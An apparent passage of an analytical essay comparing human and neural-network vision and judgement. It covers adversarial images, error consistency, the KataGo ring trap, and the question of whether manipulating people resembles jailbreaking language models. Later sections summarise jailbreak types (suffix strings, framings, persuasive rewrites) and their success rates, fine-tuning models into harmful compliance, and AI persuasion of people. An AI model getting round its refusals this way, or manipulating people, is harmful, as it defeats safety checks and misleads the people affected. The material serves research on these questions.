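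In a test of whether people could see the changes, 50 participants saw two pictures in quick succession, for 100 milliseconds each, and judged whether they were identical. When the changes totaled 1, participants were right 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. They scored 97.4% when the pictures were obviously different, so they were paying attention. A change that people can't detect at a glance can therefore still affect a monkey's neurons. However, the reversals of preference needed larger changes, and the 51% doesn't apply to those. The test also didn't measure what people would notice if they could study the two pictures side by side.

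The bigger limitation is that the experiment didn't test what the monkey saw. The monkey only had to keep its eyes on a dot, and each attack targeted a single site. If recognition depended on an average over 100 sites, shifting one of them by 3σ would move the average by only 0.03σ. Guo and colleagues accept that it is puzzling for primate vision to seem robust when its neurons are not. They suggest that primates' object recognition may be less robust than it seems, or that the brain corrects the errors of single neurons by combining signals from many neurons or at a later stage of processing.

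### Moving some neurons and not others

A later experiment makes error correction more plausible. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) worked with three macaques, usually recording about ten sites at once. They tried to raise activity at chosen sites without changing it at the others.

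They had some success. In an example with seven sites, they targeted three in turn. The average increases were 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ, where a site's whole normal range is about 4σ. One site that normally fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second averaged 514. The untargeted sites changed much less. In other tests, they aimed for set combinations of sites, and the typical shift in the intended direction was 2.7σ, about 2.6 times the size of the side effects.

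This shows that a picture can drive a few neurons far outside their normal range without disturbing their neighbours much. If most of the population still responds as it would to the original picture, the animal might see nothing unusual. Gaziv and colleagues similarly suggest that many different states of this brain area may correspond to nearly the same percept. But they recorded only about ten sites in an area of roughly 10 million neurons, so they couldn't check how most of the population responded.

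They describe the altered pictures as nearly imperceptibly different from the originals, but this description is based on looking at the pictures, not on a test like Guo's. Their attack limited the side effects on other neurons rather than the change to the pixels, so it has no obvious place on the scale of budgets.

The attack also had to be specific to each picture. The stand-in predicted that no single pattern added to every picture would have an overall effect. The method still worked when the researchers imitated a glance around a scene by showing the monkeys eight views of it in a row, each for about 180 milliseconds, but they knew every view in advance. An attacker outside the laboratory would have to predict where the victim was about to look, or alter each view almost instantly.

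### Stand-ins that predict neurons but can't control them

These experiments used robust networks as stand-ins. To test whether an ordinary network would do as well, Prince, Wang and colleagues at Harvard fitted an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust one to neurons in face-responsive areas of two macaques' brains (*Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, 2025). For many sites, the two networks predicted the responses to new photographs about equally well.

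The researchers then chose the five most reliable sites and used each network to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, from a version meant to suppress a site's firing to one meant to enhance it. In the first monkey, the average correlation between predicted and actual firing was 0.855 with the robust network and 0.470 with the ordinary one. In the second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308, respectively. These figures measure how closely actual firing matched the predictions, not how often an attack of a given size succeeds.

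Prince and colleagues also made pictures for which one network predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses. On visual inspection, the robust network's changes emphasised the contours of faces, while the ordinary network's changes relied more on textures such as hair and fur.

The result seems to extend beyond one network design. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes tests of ten networks on five macaques, in which adversarially trained versions of both ResNets and vision transformers consistently controlled neurons as intended. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models seemed to predict brain activity equally well, but differences appeared when researchers used them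 to make images that control it.

In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) use a simple linear model to explain how a network can predict a neuron's response well and still fail to control it. The model predicts the response as a weighted sum of a picture's features. Fine detail varies little between natural photographs, so a wrong weight on it hardly affects the predictions. But an attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the largest changes are to the features whose influence the model most overestimates.

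Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron responds only to a shape feature a, while the model predicts a + 3b, where b is a texture feature. If the standard deviation across natural photographs is 1 for a and 0.05 for b, the model's predictions correlate with the neuron's responses at 0.99. An attacker then makes a change of length 1 in the direction that most increases the model's prediction, which raises a by 0.32 and b by 0.95. The predicted response rises by 3.16, but the neuron's actual response rises by only 0.32.

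This resembles an alien concept on a very small scale, because the model's predictions match the neuron's responses in ordinary cases but depend on something different. However, the mismatch could come partly from the fitting rather than from the network's own features. Wang and colleagues also note that some models whose own pictures can't drive neurons can predict which of another model's pictures will. Such a network apparently has the features the neurons respond to, mixed with others they don't respond to. That fits Freiesleben's view that a network could have some human concepts and some others.

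### Changing what people say they see

Evidence from neurons matters to the human-fallibility reply only if attacks on vision can also change people's judgments. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this on 119 people in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, which also appeared as *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. Participants saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect.

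The researchers used an ordinary ResNet-50 and three robust versions of it to make the alterations. They focused on alterations totaling 30 or less, because they estimated that people can still recognize objects through random noise of that size. For comparison, two photographs in the collection they used typically differ by about 130.

When photographs were altered using the most effective robust network, with a total alteration size of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the photograph's original category. When the alterations were designed to suggest a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect. Blending in a photograph of the target category, within the same size limit, didn't work either.

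The attack also worked on photographs unlike those the network was trained on. With ordinary pictures from the internet and social media, people chose the target 55% of the time.

It took about twice as large a change to disrupt people's vision as much as a robust network's. That network was a separately trained copy of the one that guided the attack, so the attacker had no access to the network's or people's internals. But the two networks had the same design and training, which gave the attacker an advantage it didn't have against people, so the true gap might be smaller.

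Converting the sizes lets us compare these results with attacks on networks. The figures for robust classifiers come from Reznik and colleagues, who used four networks that choose among 1,000 categories.

| Total change | Target of the attack | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A monkey's neurons | People notice the change 51% of the time at a glance (chance is 50%) |
| About 1.5 (one brightness level per value) | Ordinary network | A panda becomes a gibbon |
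| Up to 3.9 (1% per value) | Ordinary network | Bananas become a crocodile |
| About 4 | A monkey's neurons | A site responds to its least favourite category as to its favourite |
| Up to 6.1 (4/255 per value) | Four robust networks | Accuracy falls from 71–80% to 42–62% |
| 30 | People, through an ordinary network | Almost no effect |
| 30 | People, through a robust network | About 90% of answers change |
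| Up to 48.7 (32/255 per value) | People, through ten ordinary networks | Errors rise by 4 to 9 percentage points |

The last row is the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues with briefly shown photographs. They searched on ordinary networks and had a far smaller effect, even though their budget was larger than 30. The choice of stand-in network therefore matters much more than the size of the change, and the earlier experiments underestimated how far a modest change can shift people's answers.

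Even so, people are much harder to fool than ordinary networks. The change that altered most of their answers was about 8 to 20 times as large as the ones that produced the crocodile and the gibbon, partly because the attacker has access to the networks' parameters. This result also doesn't refute Wichmann and Geirhos's crocodile conjecture, which concerns changes of at most 1% per value.

### A fooled viewer or a different picture?

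Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo count an answer as an error if it differs from the category of the original photograph. But if nine in ten people no longer report a dog after the picture is altered, it's hard to see why "dog" is still the right answer, other than that the original photograph showed one.

Even a small total change can alter an image's subject, since changing a few pixels can turn a 9 into a 4. Guo and colleagues raised a similar objection to the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues. Citing other researchers, they pointed out that anyone allowed a total change above 20 can fool people by pasting in a small picture of the target, without any model of vision. Lee and DiCarlo, who co-wrote that objection, reported their main results a year later at a total of 30. If each value changes by half of its range, a total of 30 is enough to repaint a patch of about 34 by 34 pixels, which is large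 enough for a small picture of a crab.

The failure of blending partly answers the objection, because it shows that not every method of attack within the budget can reach the target category. But blending spreads a faint picture over the whole image, and the objection was about pasting in a small one. A better control would ask an artist to draw the most convincing crab possible within the same budget. If the artist did as well as the robust network, the experiment would mainly show that a budget of 30 is enough to draw a crab.

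The disruption hardly changed when people saw the pictures for anywhere between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so a slightly longer look probably wouldn't correct it. This makes the effect more impressive as a way of controlling perception, but less like an error. Seeing a crab is a mistake if a closer look reveals a dog, but if everyone still sees a crab after studying the picture for a minute, the attacker has probably turned it into a picture of a crab.

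The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because participants had only 800 milliseconds and had to pick one of nine words, so they couldn't answer "a dog with strange markings." It would help to let people describe the pictures freely with unlimited time, and to ask them to sort the altered pictures again after seeing the originals.

So neither experiment quite shows a person confidently misjudging a picture whose subject hasn't changed, which is what the human-fallibility reply requires. Guo and colleagues found a clear mismatch between a neuron's response and what the picture looks like, but they report no judgment by the animal. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo did find that people's judgments changed, though it's unclear that the new judgments were wrong.

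Their result is more useful as evidence about robust networks. When such a network changes its answer from "dog" to "crab", people often do the same after a somewhat larger change to the image, whether or not we call it a mistake. We should expect this if the network's concept is imperfect rather than alien. But the attack tests only changes that the network responds to, and a network with an alien concept might also ignore changes that people find obvious.

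## Do people and networks make the same mistakes?

Attacks show how a system fails when someone tries to fool it. Researchers can also compare people and networks by giving both the same difficult pictures and seeing which ones each gets wrong. A network with an imperfect concept should fail on roughly the pictures that people find hard, while one with an alien concept might fail just as rarely but on different pictures. Wichmann and Geirhos similarly call agreement on individual pictures a much stricter test than accuracy.

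### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate observers agree on most pictures even if their mistakes are unrelated. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed error consistency, a measure that corrects for this. It counts two observers as agreeing on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong.

Suppose each observer is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. Only agreement above that counts:

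κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two observers actually agree on 84% of the pictures, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. Unrelated mistakes give a κ of 0, and mistakes on exactly the same pictures give 1.

The measure is better at ruling out a shared strategy than at confirming one. Two observers with the same strategy should make mistakes on the same pictures, so a κ of 0 is strong evidence that their strategies differ. But two different strategies can happen to fail on the same pictures.

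A low κ is also hard to interpret when one observer is much more accurate than the other. If one is right 95% of the time and the other 70%, chance agreement is again 68%. Their agreement is highest, at 75%, when the weaker observer also gets wrong every picture that the better one does, so κ can't exceed 0.22. A network that is much more accurate than people will therefore score low even if people make all the same mistakes it does. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that differences in accuracy explain at least part of the low scores between people and networks.

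### How much agreement is there?

In the first results, from 2020, κ between people and standard image classifiers was close to zero on two of three kinds of altered picture. The classifiers agreed with one another even more than people did.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues followed this up in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), testing 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. The best networks were already more accurate than people on most of the sets, but a substantial gap in error consistency remained. More accurate networks made more human-like mistakes on five of the sets, including sketches and silhouettes, but not on the other 12.

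The networks may agree with one another because they were trained on the same pictures. Geirhos and colleagues found that two networks of different designs trained on the same pictures agreed much more than two networks of the same design trained on very different pictures. This could also explain why attacks transfer between networks but hardly to people, which was cited earlier as evidence of alien concepts. The networks may share features because they learned from the same pictures, not because networks in general form concepts in a non-human way.

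Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, give newer scores for the same 17 sets:

| Observer | κ with people | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other people | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B, a very large classifier | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP, which matches pictures with captions | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 0.31 | 71% |
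| OpenCLIP, given blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |

If every observer were right 80% of the time, these scores would mean that when one person got a picture wrong, a second person would also get it wrong 54% of the time, and OpenCLIP 42% of the time. An observer whose mistakes were unrelated to the first person's would get it wrong 20% of the time, so OpenCLIP is closer to a second person than to such an observer.

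The last row of the table bears most directly on the dispute about concepts. Wolff and colleagues closed more than half of the gap between OpenCLIP and people by slightly blurring the pictures, without changing the network. They attribute this to human vision also losing fine detail, especially when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds. If so, part of the mismatch comes from differences in the visual detail that reaches the two systems rather than from their concepts, much as the commenter under Krueger's post suspected.

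Blurring also brought the network's accuracy down to the human level, which makes a higher κ possible. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because Imagen has nearly the same accuracy and a lower κ. One could also reply that the network learned to rely on fine detail, and that blurring hides this difference without removing it.

Other recent results are mixed. *LAION-C* (2025), a test designed for networks trained on huge collections of web pictures, found values of κ between 0.15 and 0.45. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) regrouped the 2021 pictures by how hard people found them, and no network tested agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. The paper also checked whether people and networks gave the same wrong answer, which κ ignores and which is a closer test of whether the errors are of the same kind. On moderately difficult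 pictures, several networks came close to the human level on this measure, so at least some of their errors look human.

Athreya and Malladi (2026) report the best result for networks in *More Accurate, Less Human*. They tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes that ten people had also classified. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Four of those, all closed commercial models led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched the average κ between people. The median κ of the other 30 was 78% of that average.

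A model can therefore beat people at a task and still share their mistakes, at least on silhouettes. But scores from 80 pictures are noisy, and picking the best four of 45 will tend to make the models look better than they are. Silhouettes are also one of the five kinds of picture on which the more accurate networks of 2021 already made more human-like mistakes. Athreya and Malladi found that a model's rank on one visual task was often a poor predictor of its rank on another, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.62.

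### Pictures built to divide two networks

Reznik and colleagues set out to expose the mistakes of particular networks, which the earlier pictures were not chosen to do. They used controversial stimuli, which are pictures optimised so that two models give confident and conflicting answers.

The researchers took four robust classifiers (ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L) and eight categories, including lion, frog and race car. For each picture, they chose two classifiers and gave each a different target category, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. They used a program trained to generate realistic pictures, and an evolutionary search repeatedly adjusted the program's input to make each classifier more confident in its own target. Earlier researchers had altered the pixels directly, and people often couldn't recognise anything in pictures made to get two robust networks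 to disagree.

There were 1,008 stimuli, three pictures for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered category pairs. Sixty people took part, with ten judging each picture. They chose between the two target labels, with no time limit, and said how sure they were.

Each classifier matched people's answers on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures aimed at it. The majority vote of the other nine people predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. This is a low estimate of the human noise ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach given how much people disagree. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

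The average over the four classifiers had to be 50%, because each picture set two of them against each other over two labels and every human answer agreed with exactly one. The experiment could still have shown that one classifier matched people better than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose judgments followed one classifier's, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. With real people, none of the four came out ahead, so each must have given confident answers that people rejected on about half of the pictures that tested it.

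The results for other classifiers are better evidence of a general mismatch. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. On average, these agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing between two labels would give about 50% agreement. Two classifiers agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they didn't all share the same non-human way of seeing these pictures.

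This comparison is still somewhat unfair to the networks. Reznik and colleagues selected pictures that divide robust classifiers but did not select for disagreement among people, and the 17 networks had broadly similar training. The 14-point gap is therefore probably larger than it would be on pictures chosen without regard to whether they divide classifiers or people.

The more robust of the 17 classifiers were no closer to people than the less robust ones. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training constrains a network's answers only for images very close to ordinary photographs. It doesn't directly constrain where the boundary between "lion" and "race car" falls among other images.

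Reznik and colleagues can't tell whether individual people have similar weaknesses, because nobody can yet optimise a picture to fool one person's vision. They cite a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that biological visual systems may also have idiosyncratic weaknesses. The monkey whose neurons responded to a dog as though it were a pressure gauge may be an example. They do conclude that if the 17 classifiers were people, they would be highly unusual, since the classifiers agreed with the participants less than the participants agreed with one another.

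### Changes that people notice and networks ignore

Researchers can look for a large change to an input that leaves a network's answer the same, rather than a small one that alters it. This tests a system's invariances, which are the changes that don't affect its answer or internal response.

One method uses model metamers, which are pictures that produce nearly the same internal response in a network as a natural picture does. The term comes from the study of colour, where metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same. To make a model metamer, researchers can start from noise and adjust it until the network's response nearly matches its response to a natural picture, such as a photograph of a dog. If the network ignored the same differences between pictures as people do, the result should look like a dog to them.

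Feather and colleagues (2023) found that people often can't recognise a network's metamers. Reznik and colleagues report that people's success with these pictures closely followed that of other networks. When people couldn't recognise a metamer, other networks usually couldn't either, so much of the mismatch between people and a network is specific to that network.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) applies the same idea to a network's final answer. He starts with a correctly labelled picture, requires the total change to exceed some minimum, and uses the gradient to keep the label the same. On CIFAR-10 he used total changes of up to 16, more than nine times the largest total that the usual budget of 8/255 allows. The pictures turned into coloured noise, but the network still gave every one its original label with nearly 100% confidence.

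A second network, trained separately, recognised only 49% of these pictures. With random noise of the same size, it recognised only about 15%, so the altered pictures must have kept some evidence of the original object. A pilot with only five people also found a gap between people and the network, but the pilot was too small to compare this kind of change with random noise.

The search destroys evidence that people use while preserving or adding evidence that the network uses, so the network isn't quite ignoring the change. This fits the finding by Salvatore and colleagues that most of the pictures a network classifies as cats look like noise. Adversarial training didn't help, which suggests that resistance to small harmful changes and sensitivity to large meaningful ones are separate abilities.

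These errors also transfer poorly between networks when the images are larger photographs. A second network gave the same label as the first only about 10% of the time, compared with about 97% for handwritten digits. The errors are therefore weak evidence that networks share non-human concepts. They are better evidence that each network gives many pictures a label that neither people nor other networks would give them.

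### Recognisable patterns inside the attacks

Other experiments have found that people and networks have more in common. A perturbation that fools a single network usually looks like static, but Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that the static hid something people could recognise. For each of 200 photographs, they made ten slightly noisy copies, generated a perturbation for each copy with each of 270 networks, and averaged the 2,700 results. Averaging 270 unrelated patterns makes them about 16 times weaker (the square root of 270), so whatever the networks have in common stands out.

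Menn and colleagues then showed people the averaged perturbations without the photographs, adjusted to be easier to see. People picked the original object from a list of 20 categories 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing. The averaged perturbations also fooled networks more often. Four test networks had an average accuracy of 81.8% on the unaltered photographs. Perturbations made on one network reduced this to 63.3%, and averaged ones of the same size reduced it to 13.2%. The part of the perturbation inside the object's outline caused most of the drop in accuracy.

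The object people recognised was usually the one already in the photograph, but in negative. An attack on a photograph of a frog lowers the contrast of the features that identify the frog, and enough of this would make a person miss it too. So networks rely partly on features that people recognise, as one would expect if their concepts are imperfect.

However, such a faint change wouldn't hide the frog from a person, so the networks must depend on those features in a more fragile way. The averaging also removed whatever was peculiar to each network, whereas a perturbation made to fool a single network can include it. So the experiment is good evidence of overlap but can't show how much of a typical attack the overlap explains. Alterations designed on robust networks can change which animal people report seeing, so those networks overlap with people more.

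### Raising a network on a child's visual diet

Some of the difference between people and networks may come from how each learned to see. Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or colour, while networks train on sharp, colourful photographs from the start. Lu, Thorat and colleagues trained networks on pictures that gradually improved in sharpness, contrast and colour, as human vision does from birth to age 25 (*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, 2025).

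They then tested the networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with an elephant's skin. When adults name one of the two, they choose the shape about 96% of the time. A network with ordinary training chose it 34% of the time, and one version trained on the visual diet chose it 90% of the time. Another version reached 83% and lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures. Contrast mattered most, as networks trained with only the contrast changes chose the shape 73% of the time, compared with 41% for those trained with only the changes in sharpness.

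The diet also made networks harder to attack, although Lu and colleagues included no adversarial examples in it. Under the strongest version of a many-step gradient attack, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%. A change in training alone produced this large improvement, so these networks don't have to prefer texture. But the network still got most of the attacked pictures wrong.

Relying on shape doesn't guarantee human-like vision in other respects. In the tests by Geirhos and colleagues, stronger adversarial training also made networks rely more on shape, yet turning the pictures by 90 degrees cut those networks' accuracy by 50%. Lu and colleagues hid abstract shapes in natural scenes. People recognise these shapes easily, but the best network in the study found only 36% of them, compared with 15% for GPT-4o and 9% for a network with ordinary training.

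### Are non-human features alien?

Networks may also use predictive features that people don't rely on, like the sweater texture in Freiesleben's example. Ilyas and colleagues argued that some of these features mean nothing to a human viewer. Training rewards a network for using anything that reduces the loss, whether or not people can see it. On this account, an adversarial attack changes these features but barely alters the ones people use.

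Their best-known experiment tested whether the patterns carry real information. They slightly altered photographs so that a network mistook a dog for a cat, for example, and labeled each altered photograph with the network's wrong answer. Then they trained a new network on these photographs alone. The labels would have looked wrong to a person, but the new network classified ordinary photographs much better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained something that is also present in photographs of real cats.

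This doesn't settle whether the network's concept is alien. Suppose a walker recognises a plant by its flowers and a chemist recognises it by a compound in its leaves. They use different evidence for the same species, and the chemist may well be more accurate. If someone sprayed the compound on another plant, the chemist would be fooled at first. After learning about the spray, the chemist would stop trusting the test, because they had used the compound only as evidence of the species.

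Most image classifiers have no comparable way to discount a cue, which supports Freiesleben's diagnosis that the network in the panda example ranks its evidence wrongly. The features themselves are not alien, since they track real animals, but a concept that lets them override everything people consider essential to a panda comes much closer to the definition of alien.

Wolff and colleagues argue that a machine with superhuman accuracy must use features that people don't. If they are right, using such features isn't in itself a defect. A better test for a defect is whether the network still gives the right answer when those features and the ones people use support different answers.

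### A trap that Go players can see

People can disagree about the right answer for a picture, as they did over the dog that became a crab, but the board game Go leaves no such doubt. Players place stones on a grid and capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The rules exactly define these points, which players call the group's liberties.

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any person, but a team that included researchers from FAR.AI trained an adversary that beat it in nearly every game. The adversary is a weak player by normal standards. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring because KataGo doesn't defend it in time. Human players can see the danger, and people much weaker than KataGo have learned to beat it this way.

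One untested explanation is that the program learned an easier substitute for counting liberties. It might start from one stone, add up the empty points beside it, then move on to the neighbouring stones and do the same, without turning straight back. For most groups this could give roughly the right total. On a ring, it would come back around and count the same points again, so a group about to die would seem to have plenty of liberties. Large rings are rare in normal play, so training would rarely correct the mistake.

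If that is what happened, the program's concept of a liberty fits the definition of an alien concept well. It agrees with the human concept in ordinary games but follows a different rule, and it fails where a competent player would not. Yet the error is easy to understand, and a programmer who forgot to check for loops could make the same one in software. People can therefore understand a mistake without being prone to it, so an explanation that makes sense to us isn't enough to show that a network's concept is merely imperfect.

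The trap has been hard to remove, even now that researchers know about it. In work published in 2024, FAR.AI researchers tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with new variations on the ring. The defended programs seem to have learned to avoid particular traps without learning to judge reliably whether a ring of stones is safe.

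## Is manipulating a person comparable to jailbreaking a language model?

KataGo loses to the ring trap because it misevaluates the position. A language model can also fail by answering a request that it has correctly identified as harmful, much as a person can take a bribe knowing that it is wrong. The reply that humans are fallible too covers this kind of manipulation as well as misperception, so it matters whether manipulating a person works in the same way as jailbreaking a model.

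### Four ways to get a wrong response

Suppose an official has to reject plans for unsafe buildings, and a builder wants approval for an unsafe one. The builder could forge the safety test results. He could submit the plan late on a Friday, after forty safe ones, when the official is approving plans out of habit. He could offer a bribe, which changes what the official wants. Or he could write a string of random letters in the margin and find that the official approves any plan with those letters on it.

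The forgery works only because the official knows what evidence of safety looks like, so it isn't evidence that his concept of safety is flawed. On the Friday afternoon he isn't applying the concept at all, and when he takes the bribe he knows that the building is unsafe.

The random letters are the odd case because they give the official no evidence, incentive or other reason to sign. The altered panda is the same kind of case. If the letters made him sincerely believe that the building was safe, we would wonder what he meant by "safe". But they might make him sign while he still thought the building would fall down, and then the fault would lie somewhere between his judgement and his action. To find out which had happened, we would have to ask him about the building as well as look at his signature.

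### Does a jailbroken model still register the harm?

Researchers can do something similar with a language model by examining its internal states. Zhao, Huang and colleagues studied three openly available models with seven or eight billion parameters in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). At each token, the model computes a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far. The researchers compared these lists at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the answer, which follows markers closing the user's turn.

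At both points they computed one average for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it accepted, then checked which average the model's mistakes were closer to. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted were mostly closer to the harmful average. Just before the answer, these requests were closer to the harmless average. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The models therefore seem to represent whether a request is harmful partly separately from whether to refuse it.

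The researchers also tested whether these numbers affect what the model says. They calculated:

harmfulness direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

They calculated a refusal direction in the same way, from refused and accepted requests. They then gave a model harmless requests and asked it whether each could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction to the model's internal state flipped its answer to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although in ordinary use the same change makes the model refuse. The harmfulness direction comes close to meeting Freiesleben's two conditions for crediting part of a network with a concept, since it responds to harmful requests and changing it changes the model's judgement. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation between harmfulness and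 refusal in certain layers of models from five families.

Zhao and colleagues then looked at successful jailbreaks. They checked how often the model's own internal state still classified the request as harmful, and how often a separate safety program, Llama Guard 3, did so from the text. The ranges cover the three models:

| Type of jailbreak | Still harmful by the model's own state | Harmful according to Llama Guard 3 |
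| --- | --- | --- |
| A meaningless string added to the request | 91–100% | 98–100% |
| A ready-made framing around the request | 54–100% | 50–91% |
| The request rewritten to be persuasive | 42–75% | 0–18% |

The meaningless strings, which look the most alien, changed the model's classification of harm the least and mostly suppressed its refusal. Persuasion more often changed the classification. On this evidence, a model that gives in to a meaningless string is more like an official who signs against his own judgement than an official with a strange idea of safety.

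Part of this pattern has a simpler explanation, though. A string leaves the original request in place, while persuasion rewords it, so a crude detector of dangerous words would also do well on the strings and badly on the persuasion. The contrast is even stronger for Llama Guard. The persuasive versions may be harder for anyone to recognise as harmful, so it would help to know how people classify them. The models are also small and old by current standards.

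A further experiment looks more like bribery. The researchers trained models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their internal classification of those requests hardly changed. So the human-fallibility reply is correct that compliance is poor evidence that a model has an alien concept of harm.

### An artificial opponent that steers people's choices

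Similar methods can find weaknesses in people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained an artificial opponent to push people towards particular choices. Training it directly on people would have taken far too many games, so they used a network trained to predict human choices as a stand-in, as in the attacks on monkeys' neurons. They then tested the opponent on new people.

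In the simplest task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a happy or sad face depending on whether the choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the opponent set which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it couldn't reward one square more often than the other. The stand-in had learned from 484 people, and the opponent then played 157 others. They chose the square it was steering them toward 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen both squares equally often.

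The opponent mainly worked by placing rewards on the other square when the person was unlikely to pick it. When someone tended to try that square once and then switch back, the opponent put a reward there just after they had left. This exploited the person's habit, but it also hid those rewards from them. In the results players saw, the preferred square gave rewards more often, so preferring it was quite reasonable.

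The second task tests habit more directly. People saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for 90% of them and hold back for the rest. The opponent could change only the order of the shapes and was given no information about the individual player. It placed more of the rare shapes late in the task, when people had become more likely to press automatically. Among 139 people, the average number of errors rose from 9.5 with a random order to 11.7. These extra errors are not evidence that people had lost the concept of a blue triangle.

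In the third task, which was about trust, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some with the opponent. The researchers tripled the investment, and the opponent chose how much to return. One version of the opponent, trained to earn as much as possible and tested on 209 people, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than an opponent that repaid at random. This old confidence trick works by giving people false evidence about someone's intentions.

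The researchers also tested each opponent against a kind of player it wasn't trained to exploit. The first task's opponent scored 70% against people but only 55% against a simple learning algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each choice brings. The opponent trained on that algorithm scored 73% against it and 58% against simulated people. So an exploit can work across many people and largely fail on a different kind of learner. Exploits transfer between networks in much the same way, and an observer built like the simple algorithm might find our weaknesses as foreign as we find those of neural networks.

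### AI systems that persuade people

Language models can now influence people through conversation, a much richer channel than happy and sad faces. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

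| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems' lead seems to come from the volume of text they produce. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

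Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05).

A person who changes their mind after hearing many relevant claims isn't malfunctioning, especially if they have no time to check them. If the claims are false, the persuader is faking evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that people may treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, a habit that a persuader could exploit. None of these explanations requires a flaw in anyone's concept of a good policy.

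The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a chat with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and a chat with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI may well have changed what people wanted to do with their money, but it is hard to call giving to charity an error.

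These results show how well AI systems argue. They don't show that the systems have found a hidden vulnerability in the human mind, but they don't rule one out, because the researchers told the models to use information and didn't have them search for strange inputs. Dai's worry about arguments that are overwhelmingly persuasive but wrong is about much stronger optimisation than was used here.

### Do human persuasion techniques work on models?

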